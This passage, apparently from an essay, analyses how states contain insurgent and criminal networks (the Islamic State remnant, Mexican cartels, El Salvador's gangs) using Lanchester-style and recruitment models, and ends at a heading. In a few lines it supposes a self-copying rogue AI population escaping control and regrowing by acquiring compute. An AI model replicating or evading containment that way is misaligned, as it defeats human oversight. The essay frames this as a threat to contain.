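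These are good results, but they may overstate how much the group has weakened. A return to the 2013 level is not very reassuring by itself, because the group was then preparing to take Mosul. The group also leaves many attacks unclaimed to hide how active it is. Since most of its targets in 2025 belonged to the SDF, attacks may have fallen partly because the SDF had given up so many positions. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Oversight Report Warns of Looming ISIS Resurgence*, on the inspectors' previous quarterly report, described a sharply higher risk of resurgence after the prison escapes and the change of alliances. In August, Syrian forces arrested an alleged senior ISIS official near Manbij, their most prominent such capture since the American withdrawal, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria announces capture of senior ISIS official near Manbij* (2026).

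Outside the Middle East, the Islamic State is more active. Its branch around Lake Chad, Islamic State West Africa Province, carried out more than 500 attacks between January and October 2025, or about 50 a month. That is more than twice the rate in Syria in the second half of the year. According to FDD's *UN report* (2026), the UN monitors found in their next report, which covers the period to June 2026, that Africa had become the main battlefield for both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The Islamic State's deputy leader, who had run its West African office, died in May 2026.

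Most of these African branches started as local insurgencies that swore loyalty to the Islamic State, but they share money, propaganda and sometimes people with its old remnant. In August 2025 Iraqi authorities broke up a network that was moving funds and fighters to West Africa, which led to arrests in Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar. Not every branch grows. The one in northern Somalia was down to 200 to 300 fighters after a long offensive in the mountains there. Whether governments have contained the Islamic State therefore depends on which countries one counts.

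### Why the last fighters are the hardest to find

In "Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard" (2009), published in the journal *Operations Research*, Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School offered a mathematical explanation for remnants like these. Their model has a government force of size G fighting I insurgents, who hide among a much larger population of P people. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, restates it with different letters. In the notation of the original, the equations are:

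dG/dt = β − αI

dI/dt = −γG[μ + (1 − μ)(I/P)] + θ(C)

C = γG(1 − μ)(1 − I/P)

In the first equation, the government's force gains β reinforcements per unit of time and loses α soldiers for every insurgent. In the second, each soldier strikes γ people per unit of time. A share μ of the strikes rests on good information and hits insurgents. The rest hit people at random, and only a fraction I/P of them are insurgents. The third equation gives C, the number of innocent people hit. Their suffering brings the insurgents θ(C) new recruits.

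Suppose that every four innocent casualties produce one recruit, and that the government makes 100 strikes, 19 of them with good information. If insurgents are very rare, it hits 19 insurgents and about 81 innocent people. Those 81 casualties produce about 20 recruits, so the insurgency grows by about one. If 21 strikes have good information, the government hits 21 insurgents and about 79 innocent people, which produces just under 20 recruits, and the insurgency shrinks. At this rate of recruitment, the government needs good information for more than a fifth of its strikes to make progress against a small group.

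In general, if recruits are a fixed proportion θ of innocent casualties, the government cannot eradicate the insurgency when μ is at or below θ/(1 + θ). Below that threshold, the best it can do is hold the number of insurgents at

I* = P[1 − 1/((1 − μ)(1 + θ))]

In the example with 19 good strikes, this comes to about 1.2 per cent of the population. At that level, about one of the 81 random strikes hits an insurgent, which cancels out the extra recruit.

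This formula does not include the size of the government's force or its rate of fire. More soldiers strike more insurgents but also more bystanders, in the same proportion, so they only bring the insurgency to the same level sooner. The government loses the war if its reinforcements cannot keep up with its losses at that level. By contrast, using an ordinary combat model that leaves out recruitment, Kress calculates that a government able to see only a tenth of the guerrillas can compensate with about two-thirds more firepower.

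The model so far assumes information of constant quality, and a government above the threshold can win outright if the insurgency isn't already too large. Kress and Szechtman get a stronger result by letting information get worse as the insurgency shrinks. A large group leaves many traces, such as checkpoints, tax collectors and frightened neighbours, while a group of a few dozen may leave almost none. As the group shrinks, a larger share of the government's strikes goes wrong. Eventually the group gains recruits as fast as it loses members, and if it shrinks below that size it grows back. In this version some insurgents always remain, however large the government's force.

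The equations favor the government in some ways. People join the insurgency only if the government has hurt someone innocent, so ideology, wages and threats bring in no recruits. Government reinforcements also arrive at a steady rate forever, although in a real war voters or a parliament could withdraw their support.

### How well the model fits

The model fits the first round, up to 2011, quite well. More than 130,000 American troops had failed to defeat the group by 2006. The group shrank after the Awakening gave the Americans local allies who knew its members by sight, but copies of a program would have no neighbours who could identify them this way. The extra troops also arrived at about the same time, so the case can't show that information mattered more than numbers. The years from 2012 also fit if we count wrongful arrests as misdirected strikes. The Iraqi government kept using force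 after it had lost much of its information, and its sweeps through Sunni areas gave the group a grievance it could use to recruit.

The model does not fit other parts of the regrowth. It can explain why a remnant survives under pressure but not why it grows when the pressure ends. If the government's force in the equations falls to zero, casualties and recruitment both stop, and the insurgency stays the same size. To explain growth, the model would need a source of recruits that does not depend on what the government does. The Islamic State had several such sources, including escaped prisoners and the tens of thousands of foreigners who travelled to Syria, most of whom had not lost anyone to an Iraqi or American strike.

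The link between civilian deaths and recruits is also questionable. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa killed thousands of civilians, yet the Islamic State kept shrinking afterwards. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, propose versions of the model in which recruitment levels off or even falls once the damage is great enough, because the survivors are exhausted or the insurgents can no longer reach them. They cite the brutal campaigns in Guatemala and El Salvador. Kress allows a similar exception, concluding that a state can eradicate an insurgency if it completely ignores civilian casualties. Sri Lanka came close to ignoring them completely in its final offensive against the Tamil Tigers.

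The claim that some insurgents must always survive seems too strong. In the model, the government keeps striking at the same rate even when it has little idea whom to strike, but a real government can hold its fire, or arrest people and release those it finds innocent. The equations also treat insurgents as a continuous quantity, so they can't represent the police arresting every member of a small gang such as the United Freedom Front.

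The simplest version of the model also predicts remnants that are too large. Iraq and Syria have roughly 70 million people, so 3,000 fighters are about 0.004 per cent of the population. If information is constant, the model produces a remnant this small only if μ is almost exactly at the threshold. The version in which information declines as the group shrinks is more believable, because the group would shrink until it reached the threshold. UN estimates have stayed between about 1,500 and 3,000 fighters since 2024, although a few years of rough estimates are weak evidence of a stable level.

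### The cost of keeping a remnant small

Congress provided about $15.9 billion for the American campaign over fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to the Lead Inspector General. For 3,000 fighters, that is close to $1.8 million per fighter per year. Some of the money paid for other things, including protection against militias allied with Iran, but the total excludes spending by Iraq, Syria and the other partners.

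The United States is now reducing these payments. Its main fund for training and equipping local forces against the group fell from $479 million for 2025 to $343 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $303 million. Under that request, Iraq's share would be almost two-thirds lower than in 2025. In July 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, confirmed that the whole mission would end by 30 September.

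This need not lead to the group capturing another major city, as it captured Mosul in 2014. In 2011 the remnant benefited from civil war in neighboring Syria and from a government in Baghdad that was alienating the people it needed information from. Today Iraq's forces are stronger, and the Syrian government is hunting the group instead of losing ground to it. But by the available estimates the remnant is larger than the one that regrew after 2011, and thousands of people with some connection to it have left the camps. If Syria broke apart again, the group would still have people and weapons it could use to take advantage.

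Containment, then, is a continuing expense, and it is hardest to defend politically after it has worked, because the enemy then looks too weak to justify the spending. Governments trying to contain a rogue AI population would have to keep paying through years when little happened. They might also have less time to correct a mistake. The Islamic State's remnant took Mosul about two and a half years after the American withdrawal, and a population of programs could regrow much faster if it found enough compute.

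## Mexico's campaign against cartel leaders

The Islamic State's remnant regrew after the pressure on it eased, but Mexico's drug trade has continued under pressure. For almost twenty years, with one partial pause, Mexico has pursued leadership targeting, which means killing or capturing a group's leaders in the hope that the group will collapse. Several cartels did collapse, but other traffickers took over their business, usually after a fight.

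### The kingpin strategy

The American drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) summarise the standard account of how the violence began. Before 2007, most of the illegal drugs exported to the United States already passed through Mexico, but there were only about a third as many killings as in 2020. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century, had a corrupt understanding with a small number of cartel leaders. After winning a disputed presidential election in 2006, Felipe Calderón attacked the cartels to strengthen his position, which upset that arrangement.

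President Felipe Calderón sent thousands of soldiers and police to the state of Michoacán within days of taking office in December 2006. In 2009 his government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by the end of his term in 2012 it had killed or captured 25 of them.

The Beltrán Leyva brothers were partners of the Sinaloa Cartel until soldiers arrested one of them, Alfredo, in January 2008. The others accused Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, Sinaloa's best-known leader, of betraying him and went to war with the cartel. Marines killed Arturo, the brother who led the organisation, in December 2009. Another brother and Arturo's chief enforcer then fought to succeed him, and the organisation broke up. One fragment, Guerreros Unidos, took part in the disappearance of 43 students in 2014. The leader of another, Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, kept operating until the authorities caught him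 in November 2026.

The campaign also helped create what became Mexico's largest cartel. In July 2010 soldiers killed Ignacio Coronel, who ran Sinaloa's operations in the state of Jalisco. His local allies split and fought, and one side became the Jalisco New Generation Cartel under Nemesio Oseguera, known as "El Mencho".

Eduardo Guerrero, a Mexican security analyst, counted six large trafficking organisations in 2006 and 16 by 2011. Murders of all kinds rose from fewer than 9,000 a year in 2007 to nearly 36,000 in 2021, according to official figures cited in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023). The paper also cites estimates that organised crime accounted for 125,000 to 150,000 murders between 2006 and 2018. That toll is far below the level of catastrophic harm, and Mexico continued to hold elections and its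 economy kept growing, but many civil wars have killed fewer people.

### What the crackdowns caused

Governments tend to send soldiers where trouble is already growing, so a rise in killings after a crackdown doesn't prove that the crackdown caused it. Two studies from 2015 tried to account for this.

"Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War", by the economist Melissa Dell, uses close mayoral elections to study how the federal crackdown affected violence. Mayors from Calderón's party, the PAN, were more likely to help with the crackdown. Towns where the PAN narrowly won should otherwise resemble towns where it narrowly lost, so later differences between them probably reflect the mayor. After a PAN mayor took office, the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher than after a mayor from another party did, a large effect given that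 the average chance across the sample was only about 6 per cent. Most of the dead were involved in the drug trade. Dell concluded that crackdowns had weakened the local traffickers and that rival traffickers had then tried to take their territory.

She also modelled where the drugs went, assuming that traffickers take the cheapest route along Mexico's roads from the places that produce drugs to the American border. When a PAN mayor narrowly won, she raised the cost of passing through that town in the model and recalculated the routes. In towns that gained a predicted route, the value of the drugs the authorities seized rose by nearly a fifth. Killings increased there too, mainly where several routes met. Detours presumably cost the traffickers something, so the crackdowns weren't useless, but they pushed some of the trade and violence into neighbouring towns.

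Dell studied local crackdowns of all kinds. In "The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico", Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles, Alberto Díaz-Cayeros and Beatriz Magaloni studied only the removal of leaders. They compared towns where the government had killed or captured a leader with towns where it had not, before and after the event. For some comparisons, they matched the affected town with a weighted mix of other towns whose earlier violence had followed the same course.

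Cartel-related killings rose after a leader's removal, mostly within the first six months. Murders among the rest of the population stayed elevated for longer, perhaps because gunmen without a boss turned to robbery and extortion. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in towns on the trafficking network. This design is weakened by the fact that the government doesn't choose its targets at random. A leader who is losing control of his cartel may be easier to catch, and the cartel may have been about to split anyway.

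Both studies cover only the first years of the campaign, so they can't show whether the violence would eventually have subsided.

### The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels in 2026

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who governed from 2018 to 2024, put less emphasis on catching cartel leaders. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, has renewed that emphasis under pressure from the United States.

The Sinaloa Cartel survived Guzmán's extradition in 2017. Its remaining founder, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, stayed free until July 2024, when Guzmán's sons had him kidnapped and flown to the United States, where he is now serving a life sentence. Zambada's followers and the sons' followers have been at war since. According to ABC News' *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt* (2026), an Associated Press report, about 23 per cent of Mexico's troops are now in the state of Sinaloa, and security forces have arrested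 hundreds of people from both factions. A member of a local citizens' security council said that the factions were replacing arrested members with younger and younger recruits.

The army killed Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco cartel, on 22 February 2026. The cartel's retaliation spread across 20 states and left more than 70 people dead, but it ended within days. The authorities have since arrested a series of Jalisco commanders (Cruz, 2026, *Mexico Keeps Arresting Cartel Commanders*). One of them, captured in November with the help of American intelligence, allegedly led a faction called "Los Rs" (Reuters, 2026, *Mexico captures alleged cartel cell leader in operation aided by DEA intelligence*). Mexico has also been sending imprisoned traffickers to the United States, where they will find it harder to run a business from their cells or to escape, as Guzmán twice did in Mexico. It sent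 29 in February 2025, 26 that August (Ruiz, 2025, *Lista de los 26 líderes del narcotráfico trasladados de México*) and 37 in January 2026.

Despite all this, the two cartels still dominate organised crime in Mexico, but murders have fallen sharply. Crítica's *Homicidos dolosos se redujeron 50 por ciento* (2026) gives the official daily average as 86.9 in September 2024 and 43.4 in October 2026. The average had barely changed since August, but all 32 states had fewer murders in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, including Sinaloa, despite its internal war.

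The official murder count leaves out people who vanish. According to *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025), nearly 20,000 people went missing in 2024 and remain unaccounted for. If killers have become better at hiding bodies, that explains some of the recorded fall in murders, but probably not all of it. The fall amounts to about 16,000 murders a year, so disappearances would have had to rise by about four-fifths to cancel it out.

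This is the best evidence so far against the view that removing leaders only makes things worse, but it is still weak. Over the same two years, the government sent more troops, arrested tens of thousands of people and expanded other programmes, and nobody has yet separated the effects. A fall in murders also does not mean that the drug trade has shrunk. Before 2007, Mexico had a very large drug trade and comparatively few murders, and it could again.

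### A model of recruitment

Rafael Prieto-Curiel, a mathematician at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, and his two co-authors set out to explain how the cartels could lose so many people without shrinking. Their 2023 paper, published in *Science*, models 150 cartels, which researchers had identified from newspapers and blogs. The size of cartel number i, written Cᵢ, changes like this:

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θCᵢ Σⱼ SᵢⱼCⱼ − ωCᵢ²

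The first term is recruitment, which adds ρ new members a week for every member a cartel already has. The second is arrests. The state arrests a fixed total of η cartel members a week, divided among the cartels in proportion to their shares of the total membership, C. The third is killings by rivals, where Sᵢⱼ is larger if cartels i and j fight in many states and smaller if cartel i has many allies. The last term covers dropouts and internal splits, which matter mainly for large groups.

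Nobody has a membership list, so the modellers estimated the cartels' size from their losses. They assumed that cartel members made up 10 per cent of the people murdered or missing nationally between 2012 and 2021, and 5 per cent of those imprisoned. They then searched for the starting size and rates that would best reproduce those losses. They estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, which would make them Mexico's fifth-largest employer.

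In 2021, on these estimates, the cartels recruited about 19,300 people. They lost about 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to arrests, so they grew by about 7,000. The model then projected three futures:

| From 2022 to 2027 | Weekly cartel deaths | Cartel members |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% |

In 2021, doubling arrests would have removed another 5,700 people, fewer than the 7,000 by which the cartels grew, while halving recruitment would have kept out about 9,650. Recruitment therefore looks like the better target partly because halving it is a bigger change than doubling arrests. The model also doesn't cover how a government could halve recruitment or what that would cost.

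The equation also gives a more general reason to target recruitment. A single cartel with no rivals has a stable size above zero only if recruitment, ρ, is greater than 2√(ηω), where η represents arrests. To destroy such a cartel through arrests alone, the state must therefore raise them above ρ²/(4ω), which grows with the square of recruitment. If recruitment is 10 per cent above the threshold, arrests have to rise by more than 21 per cent.

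Prieto-Curiel and colleagues also concluded that the cartels must recruit at least 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. Newspapers and politicians have repeated this number, but it doesn't fit the paper's own estimates of recruitment and losses. The cartels lost about 235 people a week to killings and arrests in 2021. They would have needed roughly that many recruits to stay the same size, and the 370 or so they took on allowed them to grow.

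The model implies that the cartels would shrink to nothing if their total membership fell below about 44,000. The fitted recruitment rate is 2.52 people a week per thousand members, and the state arrests about 110 members a week. If killings and dropouts are left out, arrests exceed recruitment below that size. Kress and Szechtman's model of insurgency predicts the opposite, that the last members are the hardest to get rid of. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about information. The cartel model assumes that the police arrest the same number of people every week however few are left to find, which is hard to believe for a group of a few hundred in hiding.

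### Objections to the model

The membership estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10 and 5 per cent. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested this by varying the totals from 40,000 to 60,000 cartel deaths over the decade and from 45,000 to 65,000 imprisonments, and got between 160,000 and 185,000 members. But in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Caulkins and colleagues called the two percentages weakly justified. They pointed out that if both were twice as high, the cartels could be twice as large and the model would work just as well.

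Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, argues that total cartel membership remains a guess without an independent measure of the recruitment rate. Researchers can use losses to estimate roughly how many recruits the cartels need, but the same number could be 1 per cent of 100,000 members or 2 per cent of 50,000. Rojas also objects to the words "the only way" in the original paper's title, since a government could reduce recruitment and make more arrests at the same time.

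The historian Benjamin Smith called the data very problematic in the Los Angeles Times article *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels?* (2023). Few murderers in Mexico go to prison, and the model leaves out the police, soldiers and politicians on cartel payrolls. Prieto-Curiel acknowledged to the newspaper that the percentages were an "educated guess" and said the total includes occasional workers, such as farmers who grow opium poppies. This helps explain the gap between his figure and that of Guerrero, who put the cartels' core at 23,600 people. CASEDE, a Mexican security research group, notes that Guerrero left out street dealers, lookouts and extortion collectors.

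The most important criticism for policy is that cartels can respond by raising pay. Caulkins and colleagues calculate that a 1 per cent rise in American retail drug prices would bring in about $1.5 billion a year, or more than $8,500 for each of the 175,000 supposed members. *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that some low-level members earned as little as $140 a week, or about $7,300 a year, citing logs allegedly found where soldiers ambushed Oseguera. A price rise that American customers would hardly notice could therefore more than double their pay. This undermines the case for prevention as well as for arrests, because the only effect of a programme that made cartel work less attractive might be higher pay for members.

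*Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025), which models how to divide the budget between security and social programmes, is also less favourable to prevention than the 2023 paper. It found that Mexico's existing split was close to optimal but that the total budget was too small to reduce violence much.

The recent fall in murders is evidence against the 2023 projections, in which violence kept rising even if arrests doubled. The official murder count isn't a direct test, though, because the projections covered deaths of cartel members, including those missing. Recruitment may also have fallen, but no one has measured it. Prieto-Curiel's 2025 estimate of 183,000 members and 20,500 recruits a year assumes the earlier trends continued, so it can't be used to check whether they did.

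### When losing a leader matters

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether removing leaders works against insurgents and terrorists. In "When Heads Roll" (2009), Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. She counted a removal as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years. Groups that had lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that had not. However, states try hardest to remove the leaders of groups they find hard to defeat, so the groups that lost leaders may have been tougher to begin with.

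Patrick Johnston's "Does Decapitation Work?" (2012) deals with this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Success depends partly on luck, such as whether the leader is in the house when the bomb falls, so the groups in both sets should be similar. Across 118 attempts in 90 counter-insurgency campaigns, removing the leader raised the government's chance of winning by roughly 30 percentage points. A government with good informers will hit more of its targets and may already be winning, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is fairer than Jordan's.

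Bryan Price's "Targeting Top Terrorists" (2012) examines how long 207 terrorist groups lasted. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that didn't. The effect halved by about a group's tenth year and more or less disappeared by its twentieth. Price also gave removals longer to work than Jordan did, so if a group withered over the five years after its leader's death, the removal would fail her two-year test but might count as a success in his analysis.

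The two sides agree on a good deal once we allow for these differences in method. Jordan also found that old and large groups were the most likely to survive. She argued in "Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark" (2014) that bureaucracy and popular support explain much of this. A successor can take over an established role in a group with departments, written rules and a payroll, and local support keeps bringing in money and recruits. The Islamic State's predecessor, which recovered from losing most of its leaders in 2010, kept personnel files and paid salaries. But the Shining Path depended on its founder, Abimael Guzmán, whose followers treated his writings as doctrine, and its defeat in 1992 followed his capture.

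Price also distinguishes groups built around values from groups built around profit. Terrorists may follow a leader because they believe in him, and a deputy can't simply inherit that loyalty. A trafficker's employees need someone who will keep paying them. By this account, Mexico was a poor place to try targeting leaders, because the Sinaloa Cartel was large, decades old and profitable.

Targeting leaders can also destroy a cartel without ending the drug trade. After Mexico broke up the Beltrán Leyva organisation, American customers still wanted drugs, and other traffickers were willing to supply them. Defeating an insurgency, by contrast, may end the war, because often no other army is fighting for the same cause.

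Removing people has worked better where those people were scarce. Caulkins and colleagues mention that LSD ran short around 2000, after the authorities shut down some major producers, because few chemists could make it in quantity. They know of no case in which a highly profitable drug business failed for lack of ordinary workers. A criminal group can therefore survive the loss of many members, including leaders, as long as it can easily replace them and customers keep paying. A rogue AI population that could copy itself would replace its losses even more easily.

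## El Salvador's mass arrest of gang members

A group that easily replaces its losses may still collapse if the state removes its members faster than it can recruit. Mexico was far slower than that. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that it arrested about 3 per cent of its cartel members in 2021. El Salvador, a country of just over six million people, arrested more than 60,000 alleged gang members and collaborators in the year from March 2022. Most estimates had put the gangs at roughly that size. The gangs have not recovered, which is the strongest recent evidence that states can crush criminal networks.

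### The gangs before 2022

The two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, began in Los Angeles and spread to El Salvador in the 1990s, when the United States deported many of their members. By the 2010s they had perhaps 60,000 to 70,000 members. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, reported in 2017 that they were present in 94 per cent of the country's municipalities. They took regular payments from bus companies, shops and street sellers, and killed people who refused to pay. Someone who lived in one gang's area could not safely visit a relative in the other's.

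They were also poor. In 2016 the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro and the New York Times estimated from police evidence that MS-13 took in about $31 million a year. Shared equally among 40,000 members, that would have been $65 a month each.

Earlier governments had tried both force and negotiation. Under a policy called Mano Dura ("iron fist"), police arrested almost 20,000 alleged gang members in about a year from July 2003. Judges released most of them for lack of evidence, and in 2004 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the arrests. Governments also gave each gang its own prisons, where leaders from different neighbourhoods could meet and direct members outside by phone. In 2012 officials moved gang leaders to more comfortable prisons as part of a truce. Murders fell by about 40 per cent, then rose to a record in 2015 after the truce collapsed.

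Nayib Bukele, who became president in 2019, seems to have made a similar deal in secret. El Faro reported in 2020, using prison records, that his officials were negotiating with jailed MS-13 leaders. In December 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of these officials, accusing the government of giving the gangs money and prison privileges in return for fewer killings and help for Bukele's party at elections. Bukele denied it. In 2022 El Faro published recordings in which one of the two officials, Carlos Marroquín, apparently told a gang member that the deal had broken down and that he had personally helped an MS-13 leader leave the country.

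### The state of exception

Gangs killed 87 people between 25 and 27 March 2022, 62 of them on 26 March. On 27 March the Legislative Assembly approved a 30-day state of exception. It has renewed the measure 57 times since, most recently until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

Amnesty International's *“Security” Without Rights* (2026) lists the rights the decree suspended. Police no longer had to tell people why they were arresting them or let them see a lawyer from the start. They could hold people for up to 15 days, rather than 72 hours, before taking them to a judge, and could intercept their communications. The decree also suspended freedom of association and assembly. Within days the Assembly raised the sentence for belonging to a gang from a maximum of nine years to a minimum of 20.

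Police first arrested people they already had on file and people with gang tattoos. Soldiers helped them search neighbourhoods house by house, and in December 2022 about 10,000 soldiers and police surrounded the city of Soyapango while teams went in to make arrests. Other arrests had much weaker grounds. Juan Pappier of Human Rights Watch told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that police officers had described daily arrest quotas, fabricated reports and arrests based only on anonymous calls (*Statement of Juan Pappier*). Some officers demanded bribes or sex from women in exchange for leaving their relatives alone. A leaked government database covering the first five months showed that prosecutors had charged most detainees with "unlawful association", and only 148 of more than 50,000 with murder.

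By October 2026 police had detained 93,000 people, according to *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*, an AFP report in La Nación.

### The fall in murders

| Year | Official murders per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 103 |
| 2019 | 35.8 |
| 2020 | 21.2 |
| 2021 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | About 1.2, at the pace to August |

The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from Galdamez's *2024 Latin America Homicide Rate* (2025). The government reported 82 murders for 2025, according to The Tico Times' *El Salvador Reports Record Low Homicide Rate Due To Gang Crackdown* (2026). Prosecutors counted 49 in 2026 up to August, a rate of about 74 a year, according to Dominicanos Hoy's *Bukele dice que El Salvador está en camino* (2026). Police recorded no murders on about 285 of the year's first 335 days, according to Diario La Página's *El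 Salvador mantiene la tendencia de jornadas con cero homicidios durante 2026* (2026).

The official homicide count leaves out suspected criminals killed in shoot-outs with the police or by other citizens, as Dominicanos Hoy points out. It also leaves out skeletons from secret graves and deaths in custody. El Salvador INFO's *Central America Homicide Rate* adds 38 uncounted deaths to one year's total, apparently 2023, which raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.0. Deaths in custody could make a larger difference, with about 570 since March 2022, or roughly 125 a year. Even if all of them were murders, the 2025 rate would be about 3.3, less than a fifth of the 2021 rate, so homicides did fall even though the official figures are too low.

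It is less clear how much of the drop in murders the arrests caused. El Salvador Now's *El Salvador must end the state of exception, Human Rights Watch says* (2026) notes that murders had been falling since 2016. More than four-fifths of the drop since 2015 came before the state of exception. But if Bukele's officials were paying the gangs for some of that earlier drop, the gangs could raise the murder rate again, as they did for three days in March 2022.

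The gangs' loss of territory is better evidence that the arrests worked than the murder statistics are. In 2021 the gangs still collected their payments and decided who could enter a neighbourhood. In February 2023 El Faro, one of the government's harshest critics, visited their old strongholds and reported that the gangs no longer controlled them and that their command structure had broken down. Pappier also said that people across the country consistently report feeling safer. Both sources had good reason to doubt the government, which makes their agreement more credible.

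### Why it worked this time

The gangs were easy to find because they lived on extortion, which requires victims to know whom to pay. A trafficker, by contrast, can hide from everyone except a few suppliers and buyers. Neighbours knew the gang members by sight, and police had often arrested them before. In Kress and Szechtman's model of insurgency, whether a government can win depends on good information of this kind. Socorro Jurídico, a Salvadoran legal aid group, estimates that a third of the detainees are innocent. If so, the police arrested about two gang members for every innocent person, and each wrongful arrest would have had to bring the gangs about two recruits to make up for their losses. Recruitment came nowhere near that, perhaps partly because most neighbourhoods soon had no working gang for an angry brother or son to join.

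The members could not easily leave, either. A gang's income came from particular streets. A member who fled to another part of the country lost his share and might end up in a rival's territory. Few had the money to live in hiding. They were also lightly armed, mostly with handguns. After the first weekend they barely fought back, unlike the Jalisco cartel, which fought back after the army killed its leader.

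But most of this was also true in 2003, when Mano Dura failed. The clearest difference is that judges released most of the people arrested in 2003, while in 2022 the courts no longer blocked the president. In May 2021 Bukele's party, which had just won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats, dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and replaced them in the same session. The Assembly then forced judges and prosecutors to retire at 60 or after 30 years' service. According to Amnesty International, it passed more than 70 decrees within a few months, about 30 of which changed criminal law or procedure.

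The government also made room for the people it arrested by opening a prison for 40,000 inmates in early 2023. It cut prisoners off from the outside, so gang leaders could no longer use the prisons as headquarters. The secret negotiations may also have helped, if they led gang leaders to expect another deal instead of preparing for a long campaign. Control of the courts still looks like the most important change, because without it many detainees would probably have been released within weeks. But it would not have been enough on its own, because the government also had to know whom to arrest.

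### The price

Amnesty International found that by the end of 2024 about 1.8 per cent of El Salvador's population was in prison, and 3.3 per cent of its men. The country's imprisonment rate is the highest in the world. Human Rights Watch estimates that it holds 117,000 people in prisons with room for at most 50,000. Former detainees described cells where prisoners took turns to lie down, and both organisations documented torture.

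If Socorro Jurídico is right that a third of the detainees are innocent, police have wrongly detained about 31,000 people. The government has released about 8,000, or 9 per cent, and officials call them part of a "margin of error". Bukele has argued that police everywhere make mistakes and that the justice system will eventually free those who should be freed. The courts have convicted about 10,500 people and acquitted 244, according to La Nación. Almost 90 per cent of detainees have had no trial. The low number of acquittals is weak evidence of guilt, because judges sometimes hear as many as 1,800 cases together. In October 2026 Bukele said he was considering early release for about 5,000 "occasional" collaborators. Human rights groups replied that the gangs had forced many such people to collaborate.

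Human rights organisations had recorded at least 470 deaths in custody by December 2025. Most of the dead had not been convicted of anything, and some had injuries that did not match the official cause of death. Socorro Jurídico had counted 554 deaths by August 2026, according to *Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (Buitrago, 2026), and found that 94 per cent of the dead had no gang ties. That share is far above the group's estimate for detainees in general, possibly because gang members' families are less likely to report a death to the group.

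If the murder rate had stayed at its 2021 level, about 3,000 more people would have died between 2023 and 2025. This is many more than died in prison, although the murder rate might have kept falling without the arrests. The comparison also leaves out the detainees who survived and what the government has done with its new powers.

Bukele won a second term in 2024 although the constitution prohibited immediate re-election, and the Assembly abolished presidential term limits in 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026; El Salvador*). The Assembly had earlier cut its size from 84 seats to 60 under rules that favour the largest party. A Foreign Agents Law now lets the government control and punish civil society organisations, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; El Salvador 2025*. Ruth López, a lawyer who investigated corruption for the human rights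 group Cristosal, has been in jail since May 2025. Bukele says he would rather be called a dictator than see Salvadorans killed in the streets.

### Honduras and Ecuador

Honduras declared its own state of exception in December 2022, at first in parts of its two largest cities, but made far fewer arrests than El Salvador. Its prisons hold about 20,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of the population. Violence still fell, though extortion continued. ACLED's *Violence has gone down during Xiomara Castro’s term* found 27 per cent less violence from organised crime in the first three years and ten months of Castro's presidency than in the same part of her predecessor's term. The murder rate in 2024 was 26 per 100,000, the lowest in about 30 years but still almost 14 times El Salvador's. Laínez (2026), in *Histórica reducción de la violencia*, reports a projected rate of 11.74 for 2026, but the security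 ministry called this figure partial, so it may not be comparable with a full year's. Murders in Honduras had been falling for a decade before the state of exception, so its effect is hard to judge.

Ecuador's crackdown on gangs had worse results than El Salvador's. Its murder rate rose from 5.7 per 100,000 people in 2018 to 45.1 in 2023, according to Americas Quarterly, as gangs fought over the cocaine trade. In January 2024 President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Voters backed a military response in a referendum that April. Murders fell that year, but the rate reached a new high in 2025, according to InSight Crime, which researches organised crime in Latin America.

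Ecuador's gangs earn money from cocaine shipped abroad through the country's ports, so they depend less on holding particular streets and can afford better weapons. Ecuador's Constitutional Court also kept its independence and struck down some of Noboa's emergency decrees. Both differences fit the explanation of El Salvador's success, though it's not possible to tell from Ecuador alone which mattered more.

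### Catching members by arresting bystanders

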